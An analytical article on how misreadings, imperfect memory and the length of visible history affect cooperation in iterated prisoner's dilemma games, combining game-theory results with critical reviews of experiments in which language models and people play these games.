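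These results don't carry over directly to the prisoner's dilemma. The opponents chose their moves with fixed probabilities and never reacted, so the best move in each round was the one with the highest expected score for that round. By the same calculation, the best move against tit-for-tat would always be to defect, and steady cooperation would count as a failure. The models were also told that players might adapt, so some of the lost points may reflect reasonable caution.

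A prisoner's dilemma opponent that always defects meets the condition, because nothing A does will change its next move. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) had models play 16 rounds against such an opponent. Defecting in every round earned 32 points, and each round of cooperation lowered the score by one point. Most models scored about 30.

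Mistral Large averaged between 18.6 and 29.8 points depending on how the researchers prompted it, and sometimes never settled on defection. Where its average was lowest, scores varied so much between games that some must have fallen below 16, the minimum for 16 valid moves, so invalid replies probably explain part of its poor result. It could also have failed to notice what the opponent was doing or failed to act on it, but we can't tell which from the scores.

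### Small error rates in long games

The formula for counting a long record also applies to following a strategy. If a model follows its strategy in 99% of rounds and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of playing 100 rounds without an error. The table shows the chances for other rates and game lengths.

| Adherence per round | Chance of 10 faultless rounds | Chance of 100 faultless rounds | Length at which a faultless game becomes less likely than not |
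|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 rounds |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 rounds |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 rounds |

Small improvements in per-round accuracy therefore matter a great deal in long games. Going from 99% to 99.9% lets a game last ten times as long before an error becomes likely.

The 37% figure depends on the strong assumption that errors are independent. With 99% adherence in every round, a model averages one error per 100 rounds whether or not the errors are independent. But the share of faultless 100-round games could range from 0%, if every game contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of games.

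Errors may well cluster in a few games. If a model plays 20 games of 100 rounds each and makes 20 errors, all in one game where it misunderstood its rule, its overall adherence is 99%, yet 95% of its games contain no error. Errors may also depend on the opponent. A tit-for-tat player whose partner always cooperates can get all 100 rounds right by repeating one word, so its record is weak evidence of what it will do after a defection.

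An error can also make the next one more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that needs no planning. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total, like a player keeping score without a printed total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested this way, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline is not just the result of an early mistake being carried forward.

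Models may become less accurate over many turns because the prompt grows longer or because it contains their earlier mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even in larger models. This is probably because language models learn to continue text in the style of what came before, so a history full of mistakes leads to more of them.

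Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. For models without such training, removing earlier turns from the prompt reduced the effect, but asking the models to check their answers did not fully eliminate it.

GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy when it reasoned before answering. If its errors were independent, that would mean about 99.99% accuracy per step.

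It isn't clear how much of this applies to games. The models in Foster's experiment reasoned before each choice, but their earlier choices still affected later ones. Mistakes are also harder to spot in a game record than in a running total, which anyone can check by redoing the sum. A mistaken defection in round 12 looks like any other defection. If the record contains only moves, a model in round 13 can't identify the defection as a mistake and may continue as if it were part of its strategy.

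## How one mistake changes the rest of the game

Once a mistaken defection is in the record, the other player may respond to it, and that response goes into the record too. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated so far. Before round 5, A misreads B's last move as a defection. Neither player makes another mistake.

| | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
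| **A** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| **B** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

In round 5, A defects to punish a defection that never happened. In round 6, B copies A's defection while A copies B's cooperation from round 5, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

Only another mistake can break this pattern, and it may make things worse. After round 8, tit-for-tat requires A to defect and B to cooperate. If A misreads B's defection as cooperation, both cooperate from round 9 on. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection, both defect from round 9 on.

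### Two tit-for-tat players

Let e be the chance that a player misreads the other's last move, in either direction. Let p_t be the chance that A cooperates after t rounds, which by symmetry is also B's chance. A cooperates next time if B cooperated and A reads this correctly, or if B defected and A misreads it:

p_(t+1) = (1 − e) × p_t + e × (1 − p_t)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p_(t+1) − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) × (p_t − 1/2)

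Both players start by cooperating, so p_0 = 1 and the distance from one half starts at one half. Each round multiplies it by 1 − 2e. Therefore

p_t = (1 + (1 − 2e)^t) / 2

If e is above zero, however small, the chance of cooperation eventually falls to one half, as if each player were tossing a coin.

Suppose two players start by cooperating and then always intend to copy each other's last move, but each misreads that move 2% of the time (e = 0.02). This rate is an illustration, not a measurement of any model. Each player's chance of cooperating is 98% in round 2, 83% in round 11 and 56% in round 51, and it averages about 62% over 100 rounds. In those 100 rounds, the players make about four misreadings between them, which lead to about 75 defections in 200 moves.

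In the long run all four outcomes become equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the general formula for this average, (R + S + T + P)/4. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) had already shown that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance.

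"Arbitrarily low" applies to very long games. In a ten-round game with e = 0.02, the players still cooperate 92% of the time. With e = 0.001, they cooperate about 95% of the time over 100 rounds, and the chance of cooperation takes almost 350 rounds to fall to 75%.

Many experiments pair the model with a scripted opponent that never misreads anything. That halves the number of errors, but each error can still affect later moves. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the model misreads 2% of its moves, the model cooperates in about 71% of the rounds in a 100-round game.

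### Grim trigger and the growing record

A tit-for-tat player checks one entry per round. A grim trigger player has to know whether B has ever defected, and a model that keeps nothing between calls has to check the whole record again each time. If it misreads each cooperative entry as a defection with probability r, the chance of finding at least one false defection among n entries is

1 − (1 − r)^n

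With r = 0.1% and 100 entries, that is 9.5%.

That is the risk in a single round, but over a 100-round game the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 99 = 4,950 entries. If all these readings were independent, it would have a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one false defection, and it would more likely than not have seen one by round 38. But a model may read the same line the same way every time, in which case rereading adds no risk and the chance for the whole game stays at about 9.4%. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

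Suppose both players follow grim trigger, and just before round 30 A misreads the record and concludes that B has defected. A defects in round 30. In round 31, A reads the record correctly, sees that B has never defected, and cooperates again. But B defects in that round because A really did defect in round 30. In round 32, A sees that B defected in round 31, and both players defect for the rest of the game. A misread the record only once, but from round 30 to round 100 each player scores 74 points instead of the 213 they would have scored by cooperating.

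A tit-for-tat opponent would not restore cooperation either. It would retaliate only once, in round 31, but that one defection would trigger A to defect permanently. If B always cooperated, A would return to cooperation after its misreading.

Overlooking a defection changes the outcome less than seeing one that didn't happen. A might overlook B's first defection and cooperate once more, but after 20 rounds of mutual defection, A would have to overlook all 20 of B's defections to cooperate again. Misreadings can therefore start mutual defection between grim trigger players much more easily than they can end it.

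### Strategies that recover

Win-stay lose-shift recovers from the misreading in round 4 within three rounds.

| | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| **B** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |

A treats its round 4 score as 0 points, so it switches to defection. In round 5, A earns 5 points and keeps defecting, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both earn 1 point in round 6, so both switch back to cooperation.

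We can also work out how often two such players cooperate when misreadings keep happening. Assume that each player knows its own last move and misreads the other's with probability e. Win-stay lose-shift amounts to cooperating if the two last moves were the same and defecting if they were different. The players' next moves will differ only if exactly one of them misreads, which happens with probability m = 2e(1 − e), whatever they did before. A cooperates if the last moves matched and A read them correctly, or if they differed and A misread:

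p = (1 − m)(1 − e) + m × e

With e = 0.02, m is 3.9% and p is 94%. Unlike with tit-for-tat, this figure doesn't keep falling as the game goes on.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, list two advantages of win-stay, lose-shift over tit-for-tat. It can correct occasional mistakes, and it exploits players who always cooperate.

Under this repair, only the player who made no mistake loses points. In rounds 5 and 6, A earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, while B earns 1 point instead of 6. An opponent could therefore defect on purpose without losing anything. Against an opponent that always defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every other round, so the defector averages 3 points per round, as much as from mutual cooperation. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared several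 strategies in tournaments and simulations and concluded that win-stay lose-shift, which they call Pavlov, is "not robust".

Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections at random, also limits the damage. Each retaliation has a one-in-three chance of being the last, so a cooperative move misread as a defection leads to two defections on average instead of an endless series.

A player who forgives too often can be exploited. Suppose A forgives a defection with probability g, and B deliberately defects once and then cooperates. B scores 5 points in the first round and an average of 3g in the second, compared with a total of 6 for cooperating twice, so B scores more by defecting when g exceeds one third. Molander similarly found that some unconditional generosity can make up for noise without inviting exploitation.

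If g is the chance of forgiving, the long-run share of defections between two generous players is (1 − g)e / (g + 2e(1 − g)). The table uses g = 1/3 and shows the share of cooperative moves.

| Chance of misreading | Tit-for-tat, first 100 rounds | Tit-for-tat, long run | Win-stay lose-shift, long run | Generous tit-for-tat, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.4% | 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 50% | 94.2% | 96.3% |
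| 10% | 52.5% | 50% | 75.6% | 85.7% |

A language model may not get the benefit in the last column. If it randomizes as poorly as the models in Foster's experiment, it will almost never forgive, and will in effect play ordinary tit-for-tat. A fixed rule such as tit-for-two-tats avoids this problem. It retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single misreading does no harm, but an opponent who defects every other round would average 4 points against it.

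### When the players disagree about the past

Game theorists distinguish errors of action from errors of perception. If A means to cooperate but defects, that is an error of action, and both players can agree afterwards that A defected. After an error of perception, the players have different beliefs about what happened. The two types correspond roughly to execution errors and reading errors.

In tit-for-tat, player A copies B's last move, so the result is the same whether A misreads that move or makes a mistake when writing its answer. The type of error matters a great deal in contrite tit-for-tat, where a player who defected without cause accepts the punishment.

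Under the contrite strategy, each player is in either good or bad standing. Cooperating always puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was in good standing and the other player was not. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

If A defects by mistake in round 5, it falls into bad standing. In round 6, A cooperates and B defects with good reason. Both are then in good standing and cooperate in round 7. Each earns 5 points over rounds 5 and 6 instead of 6, so each loses one point.

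Suppose A misreads B's move in round 4 as a defection. A defects in round 5 and considers this justified. B actually cooperated in round 4, so it considers its retaliation in round 6 justified. A sees that retaliation as another unprovoked defection. Boerlijst and colleagues follow this case move by move and find the same endless alternation as with ordinary tit-for-tat.

Wu and Axelrod report that contrition works even better than generosity among players who have adapted to noise, but they studied only errors of action. In *Coevolution of Finite Automata with Errors*, where simple programs evolved by playing repeated games, errors of perception did more harm than errors of action.

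Language models may have an advantage here because they reread the record on each call, while the player in the theory keeps its false belief about round 4. If A reads round 4 correctly on the next call, it can recognize that its own defection in round 5 was unprovoked, and contrite tit-for-tat then requires it to accept B's punishment. Cooperation returns in round 7, just as it does after an error of action. A won't recover this way if it misreads the same line again, or if the prompt contains its earlier reasoning and it relies on the false claim there.

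Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, propose a similar remedy for people. In their model, a player sometimes defects while believing that she cooperated. Her partner can ask a third party what happened, and both then act on the verdict even if one of them disagrees with it. When the benefit of helping is three times its cost, the arbitrator has to be right about 75% of the time for the remedy to work if errors are rare, and about 80% if they are common. The verdict has to depend on what really happened, so a coin toss won't work. Two language models can use an accurate shared record instead of an arbitrator, provided both read it correctly.

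### How often people forget

People in long relationships usually have no written record of each other's past actions. *Forgetting constrains the emergence of cooperative decision strategies* (Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues, 2011) measured how well people remember a partner's last move. In the experiment, 216 participants in Berlin saw photographs of simulated partners, each with a name and a move, and were later asked what each partner had done last time. They earned 5 cents for each correct answer. The moves were random, so participants could not infer a partner's last move from earlier ones.

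| Number of partners | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 22.5% |
| 15 | 24.0% |

Participants were wrong 24% of the time. A guess would be right half the time, so this is the error rate they would have had if they had guessed on about half the questions. The error rate did not depend on how many earlier moves each partner had made, but it rose when participants met other partners between two meetings with the same one. It was below 10% when the same partner appeared twice in a row, and a single other partner in between doubled it.

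The participants only had to remember moves and did not play the game themselves. But if two tit-for-tat players misremembered 9.5% of moves, the formula above gives an average cooperation rate of about 73% over ten rounds, falling to 58% in the tenth.

Stevens and colleagues then simulated populations of 99 players using nine strategies, with the same payoffs as here. Higher-scoring strategies spread until only one was left. When the simulated players forgot at the rates measured with 10 and 15 partners, always defect won 83% of the simulations and grim trigger won the other 17%. Only 6.2% of interactions in the last generation involved cooperation. With the milder forgetting measured for five partners, 12.8% did. Which strategy wins depends on which ones the researchers include, and people do cooperate in real life. The researchers suggest that people judge partners by general reputation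 instead of tracking individual moves.

People may also change strategy when their memory is under strain. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma either without interruption or with a round of the card game Memory after each move. Most of the uninterrupted students played variants of win-stay lose-shift, and the rest played generous tit-for-tat. The interruptions made generous tit-for-tat more common. Students who kept to the more complex strategies did better in the prisoner's dilemma but worse at Memory.

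Later experiments give mixed evidence on how general this effect is. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) found that people used strategies less well when a second task made them keep updating their memory, but not when they only had to hold information in mind. Mieth, Bell and Buchner (2016), in *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations*, found no effect of mental load on cooperation in a version of the game where players move in turn.

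People play inconsistently for reasons other than forgetting. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger and explained how that strategy works. After defecting once, a participant could only lose points by cooperating again. Even so, 40% to 54% of participants, depending on the group, made this mistake at least once. It became less common with experience but never disappeared, and participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made it less often.

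## How much history the model is shown

With a longer record, a player has more information about its opponent, but it also has more to misread and still sees old defections. Researchers can test the net effect by changing the length of the history window and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

### Llama 2's drift back to cooperation

Fontana and colleagues ran this test in 2024 to choose how many recent rounds to show the models in their other experiments. Each model played 100-round games against a scripted opponent that always defects, so the best play was to defect in every round.

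Llama 2 turned to defection after about five to ten rounds, whether it was shown the full record or only the last ten rounds. It kept defecting with the ten-round window, but with the full record it soon began to cooperate again. After round 50 it cooperated almost every time and lost about a point per round by doing so. Window size did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 played. Llama 3 kept defecting even with the full record, while GPT-3.5 moved toward defection much more slowly.

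The researchers suggest two causes, which may have worked together. Llama 2 may be biased toward positive ideas such as cooperation, and it may be poor at extracting useful information from long prompts. If the record influenced the move less as it grew, the bias would gradually determine more of the model's choices. The researchers used a ten-round window for the rest of their experiments because windows of about that size produced the defection they expected.

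### Seven models, four games and nine windows

*The Memory Curse* tests history windows on a much larger scale and finds the opposite pattern, with cooperation usually falling as the record grows. It uses seven open-weight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B, and has copies of the same model play each other. The record shows every player's moves and points for the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, but not the model's earlier reasoning.

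With four games and three runs per condition, the study has 756 games in total. They probably ran the full 500 rounds, because the study describes its games as 500 rounds long and its count of 378,000 reasoning texts is exactly 756 × 500. However, the methods section gives each game a 99% chance of continuing after every round, up to 500 rounds, which would make the average game about 100 rounds long.

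| Game | Everyone cooperates | One player defects | Everyone defects | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 200 each | 300 for the defector | 100 each | 50% |
| Public goods game | 1.5 each | 2 for the defector | 1 each | 50% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 5 each | 6 for the defector | 2 each | 25% |
| Trust game | 10 each | 20 for a defector in the first role | 4 each | 62.5% |

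In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot, which grows by half and is then split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims differ, both receive the lower one, but the lower claimant gains 2 more points and the other loses 2. The trust game resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the player in the second role gets 6 points for defecting against a cooperator, less than the 10 for mutual cooperation.

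The last column extends the earlier calculation for a player facing opponents who never forgive. If T, R and P are the payoffs for defecting alone, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, cooperation is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P). The prompt gives this chance as 99%, so a patient player has good reason to cooperate in all four games, and this reason doesn't weaken as the window grows from 2 to 80.

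Yet cooperation often fell. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves at each window for five of the 28 combinations of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
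| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, trust game | 5.3 | 100 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 39.3 | 37.6 | 34.8 |

The study classes 18 combinations as "memory cursed", meaning that cooperation declines severely and steadily, and ten as "memory immune", meaning that cooperation is at least 95% at every window. Its appendix tables support the overall pattern but not every label.

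Cooperation is lower at window 80 than at window 2 in all 18 "cursed" combinations. It drops by more than 20 percentage points in 15 of them, but by only three points for Mistral in the trust game. Cooperation falls at every step from window 2 to window 80 in only six of the 18.

The 95% rule can't apply to window 0, where almost every combination is far below 95%. From window 2 onward, nine of the ten "immune" combinations meet the rule. Qwen in the trust game drops to 90.2% before recovering, so it fits neither label.

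The effect is weakest in the prisoner's dilemma, the usual game in this research. Five of the seven models cooperated at least 99.9% of the time at every history window from 1 to 80, and cooperation declined only in GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral. In the trust game, cooperation declined in six of the seven models.

Some declines in cooperation are also smaller than they look. In the traveler's dilemma, only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Qwen's cooperation rate falls from 88.9% at window 2 to 8.0% at window 80, but its average payoff falls only from 4.85 to 3.97 points. Two players earn 4 points each if both claim 4, and 2 points each if both fully defect, so the models had probably moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4.

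With only three runs per condition, the average may also not resemble any single run. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% cooperation in the traveler's dilemma at window 40, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. Players who cooperated almost always in one run and almost never in the other two would produce these figures.

It is also unclear how the games began. The record is empty in round 1 whatever the window, so a model's opening move should resemble its play at window 0. But Gemma 3 12B cooperated in only 2.7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds at window 0 and in 100.0% at every other window, so at those windows it must have cooperated in almost every first round. The prompt states how many past rounds the model can see, and perhaps that sentence alone changes the opening move. Otherwise, the games with longer windows must have started in some way that the study doesn't describe. The opening matters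 because an 80-round window keeps it in view for a long time.

### Replacing real rounds with invented ones

A longer window changes both the prompt's length and its content. To separate the two, *The Memory Curse* keeps the record at 80 rounds but replaces all but the most recent rounds with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table shows cooperation in the trust game for the five models in this test.

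| Model | Window 2, all real | Window 80, all real | Window 80, 40 invented | Window 80, 78 invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.0% | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% |

Cooperation rose when the researchers changed the prompt's content but kept its length, so a long prompt alone is not enough to cause the collapse.

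However, the test both removes real defections and adds invented cooperation. Cooperation rose above its window 2 level in all five models. Removing the defections alone should have returned it only to about that level, since the model sees two real rounds in both cases. The invented rounds must therefore have encouraged cooperation themselves, either as evidence of a friendly partner or as a pattern to continue. Filling the gap with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the increase comes from removing the defections alone.

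The test also does not rule out reading errors, because seventy-eight identical lines of cooperation are easier to read than a mixture of moves. This difference probably matters most early in a game, since the real record is almost uniform too once both players have settled into defection.

A second version of the test, in the traveler's dilemma, fills the older part of the record with a mix of fully cooperative and fully uncooperative rounds. When only the two most recent rounds were real, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time with the mixed filler and 41.8% with purely cooperative filler. Mistral cooperated 28.8% and 52.4% of the time, respectively. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout almost always cooperated in both cases.

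These results are noisy, though. Gemma cooperated 35.3% of the time with a fully real record and 82.3% when only two of the 80 rounds were invented. With three runs each, the difference is more likely due to chance than to two old rounds.

### Pairing long and short windows

When both players see a long history, each responds to the other's defections, so it is hard to tell whose behavior the history length changed. *The Memory Curse* therefore pairs a model that sees two rounds of history with a copy that sees 80.

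In the trust game, the copy with the longer record cooperated less in all five models tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Gemma, for example, the copy with the shorter record cooperated 38.0% of the time and the copy with the longer record 17.7%. Both copies faced the same unfolding game, which is good evidence that the record itself affects the choice.

However, the short-window model was always player 1, and the two roles in the trust game differ. Swapping the windows would show how much of the gap comes from the role. Cooperation also depended on the partner. Gemma's short-window player cooperated less than the 51.2% it reached against another short-window player, and its long-window player cooperated more than the 9.5% it reached against another long-window player.

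The study also mixes long and short windows in three-player public goods games and concludes that distrust spreads from the long-window players to the rest. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral broadly fit this. Mistral's group cooperation falls from 76% when all three players have short windows to 62% when two do, 56% when one does and 51% when none do. Llama 4 Scout's rises from 83% to 89% and then 90% as the first two long-window players are added, but drops to 46% when all three players have long windows. Llama 3.3 contributes almost every time in every group.

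These averages are uncertain. With three players who all see 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B contributes 5.2% of the time in the study's main results but 21.2% in this test, even though the condition appears to be the same in both.

### Taking away the written reasoning

The models in the main experiment wrote out their reasoning before each move. For comparison, the researchers told them to output only the move. The averages below weight all seven models equally.

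| Game | With reasoning, window 2 → 80 | Without reasoning, window 2 → 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 98% → 87% | 100% → 89% |
| Public goods game | 78% → 51% | 75% → 56% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 74% → 39% | 64% → 57% |
| Trust game | 58% → 23% | 62% → 40% |
| All four | 77% → 50% | 75% → 60% |

Cooperation fell by 27 points with reasoning and 15 points without it, so reasoning seems to make the decline worse on average.

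The study illustrates the difference using the game where reasoning hurt each model most at window 80. Llama 3.3 cooperated in all trust game rounds without reasoning and in 6.9% with it. Choosing the worst game for each model exaggerates the effect, and reasoning sometimes helped a lot. In the public goods game at window 80, Gemma never contributed without reasoning but contributed 53.0% of the time with it.

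GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell just as far without reasoning, from 96.8% to 25.3%, but the decline began at longer history windows. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer, so telling them to output only the move may not have stopped them from reasoning.

The data for window 3 also seem to have a problem. Without reasoning, Gemma contributes 0% at windows 2 and 5 but 79.2% at window 3, close to its 71.0% there with reasoning. Llama 3.3 in the trust game and Llama 4 Scout in the traveler's dilemma also shift suddenly at window 3 toward their figures with reasoning. The window 3 runs may have used the wrong prompt, which is one reason to leave them out of any comparison.

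### Counting words and training for the long term

To explain why some models kept cooperating, *The Memory Curse* counts words in their reasoning. It classifies terms such as "future", "signal" and "mutual benefit" as forward-looking, and terms such as "risk", "punish" and "pattern" as reactions to history. At window 80, forward-looking terms made up an average of 50% of the matched terms in the "immune" combinations and 34% in the "cursed" ones.

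In a separate count, words about distrust were about as common at window 80 as at window 2, while words about cooperation became rarer. In GPT-OSS-20B, cooperation words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand. The researchers conclude that the models lose cooperative intentions rather than become more suspicious.

Word counts are a crude measure of intentions. The study counts "consistently" as a reaction to history, even in one of its own examples, where Llama 4 Scout notes that both players have consistently made the cooperative claim. It also counts "mutual" as cooperative language, even in "mutual defection". A model may also write less about cooperation because cooperation has already collapsed, in which case the collapse caused the change in wording rather than the reverse.

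The researchers therefore fine-tuned Mistral 7B to change its reasoning directly. They collected reasoning from public goods games and selected forward-looking examples using keywords and scores from another language model. Removing near-duplicates left 1,751 training examples. With a history window of 80, the fine-tuned model cooperated far more in all four games, including three it had not trained on.

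| Game at window 80 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

Because 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, the model could have learned to cooperate without learning to think ahead, even though the researchers didn't select examples by their final move. Training another copy on cooperative examples with little forward-looking language would help distinguish the two effects.

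The trained model also cooperated more in the traveler's dilemma, so it hadn't simply learned to repeat a label. Cooperation is labeled A3 in that game but A0 in the public goods game. The transfer to the traveler's dilemma was less stable than the others, and at some windows 12% to 25% of runs still collapsed into undercutting.

Games between copies of the trained model can't show whether it still responds to its opponent, because a model that always cooperates would score 100% in all of them. Against a scripted opponent that always defects, such a model would keep losing points, while one that plans ahead should soon stop cooperating.

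### Cutting the record in the middle of a game

If seeing old defections makes a model cooperate less, deleting them partway through a game might make it cooperate more. *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula et al., 2026) tested this with GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 20-round games against an opponent that always defects. After 14 rounds, the researchers deleted the opponent's defections from the record, cut the record to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control.

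The paper reports that cooperation fell by 5.46 percentage points after this point, but it fell by almost as much in the control. This weakens the paper's conclusion that erasing the evidence of defection deepens the collapse in cooperation.

| Change to the record | Before | After | Change in points | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 25.2% | 19.8% | −5.36 | |
| Defections deleted | 26.9% | 21.9% | −5.06 | +0.30 |
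| Last three rounds kept | 24.9% | 20.5% | −4.37 | +0.99 |
| Last seven rounds kept | 25.5% | 18.4% | −7.04 | −1.68 |

Each row covers 48 games, with 288 moves after the cut. A difference of 0.99 points is about three moves. Even if every move were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about 4 points, so none of the three edits had a detectable effect. Monoli and colleagues treat the seven-round record as the most severe cut, although it keeps more history than the three-round record.

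Cooperation in the control group fell mainly because of how the games began. In half of the games the models saw the record, and all of these models cooperated in the first round. After one defection by the opponent, cooperation in the control group dropped to 4%. The first round adds about 7 points to the 14-round "before" average. Without that round, cooperation in the games with a visible record was about 10.4% before the cut and 9.2% after it.

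In the other half, the models never saw the record, so editing it could not affect them. Their cooperation still fell by 0.7 to 6.0 points, depending on the group. This spread is larger than any difference from the control in the table.

Monoli and colleagues also asked some models to write reflections, which stayed in later prompts after the researchers had edited the record. Cooperation fell by 8.26 points with reflections and 2.65 without them. The researchers argue that the models relied more on their own earlier explanations than on the edited history. That is possible, but cooperation fell by similar amounts in the control group, whose history was not edited: 7.84 points with reflections and 2.88 without. Deleting the reflections along with the moves would be a better test.

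The choice of opponent also made a recovery unlikely. The opponent always defected, so a record cut to the last three rounds still showed three defections and gave the model no new reason to cooperate. Even when the researchers deleted all the old defections, the opponent kept defecting.

### Why longer records can push play either way

In Fontana and colleagues' experiment, showing Llama 2 more history made it cooperate with an opponent that always defects, which lowered its score because defection is the best reply to that opponent. In *The Memory Curse*, more history usually made models defect against copies of themselves. This also lowered scores, because lasting cooperation gives the best joint result in most of that paper's games.

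The causes are probably different. Against an opponent that always defects, every extra line of history is more evidence that it will defect again, so a player that uses the record well has no reason to return to cooperation. Llama 2's drift suggests that the record came to have less influence on its moves. In the games between copies, the record seems to have had more influence as it grew, since adding 78 invented lines of cooperation changed how the models played.

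A longer visible history can make old patterns harder to change. Suppose each player cooperates if the other cooperated in at least half of the visible rounds, and both have been defecting for a long time. If A starts cooperating again, B follows after one round with a window of 2 rounds, but only after 40 rounds with a window of 80. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, A loses 1 point in each round before B follows, for a total of 1 point with the shorter window and 40 with the longer one.

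The same rule also protects cooperation. After 80 rounds of mutual cooperation, B needs to see 41 defections before it stops cooperating. A single mistake therefore does no harm, but A could exploit B for a long time. A long window makes both good and bad patterns last, so the opening rounds matter more.

This is only an illustration, but it fits several of the results. Models that began by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma kept cooperating at every window size, while runs of the same model in the traveler's dilemma could end up at opposite extremes. Gemma's reasoning in the trust game also fits. With a window of 2, it responded to a defection by trying cooperation again to break the pattern, but with a window of 80, its reasoning cited the other player's steady defection and gave no reason to change.

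The simple rule assumes that the models read the record correctly. *The Memory Curse* describes no comprehension questions, so we don't know how often they did. In one example, Gemma played the trust game with no history and wrote that cooperating "guarantees a modest payoff (10 points)", when it earns only 2 if the other player defects. The paper presents this as short-sighted defection, but at least part of Gemma's reasoning was a clear misunderstanding of the rules. In another example, from round 500 of a public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning only copies out the previous round before the model defects. This could reflect a settled judgment or the mechanical continuation of a pattern.

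### Limited memory in people

*The Memory Curse* compares its findings with experiments on people in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma and colleagues, 2021). According to its summary, people with too much history cooperated less because past noise overwhelmed them and they held grudges. The summary also suggests that people normally avoid this by remembering the past in compressed form, which makes it easier to forgive.

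The simulations by Stevens and colleagues, in which forgetting almost eliminated cooperation, involved a different kind of forgetting. Their simulated players got a partner's last move wrong, while a short history window shows the last move correctly and omits older ones. Limited memory may therefore help cooperation when it removes old grievances and harm it when it replaces recent facts with guesses.

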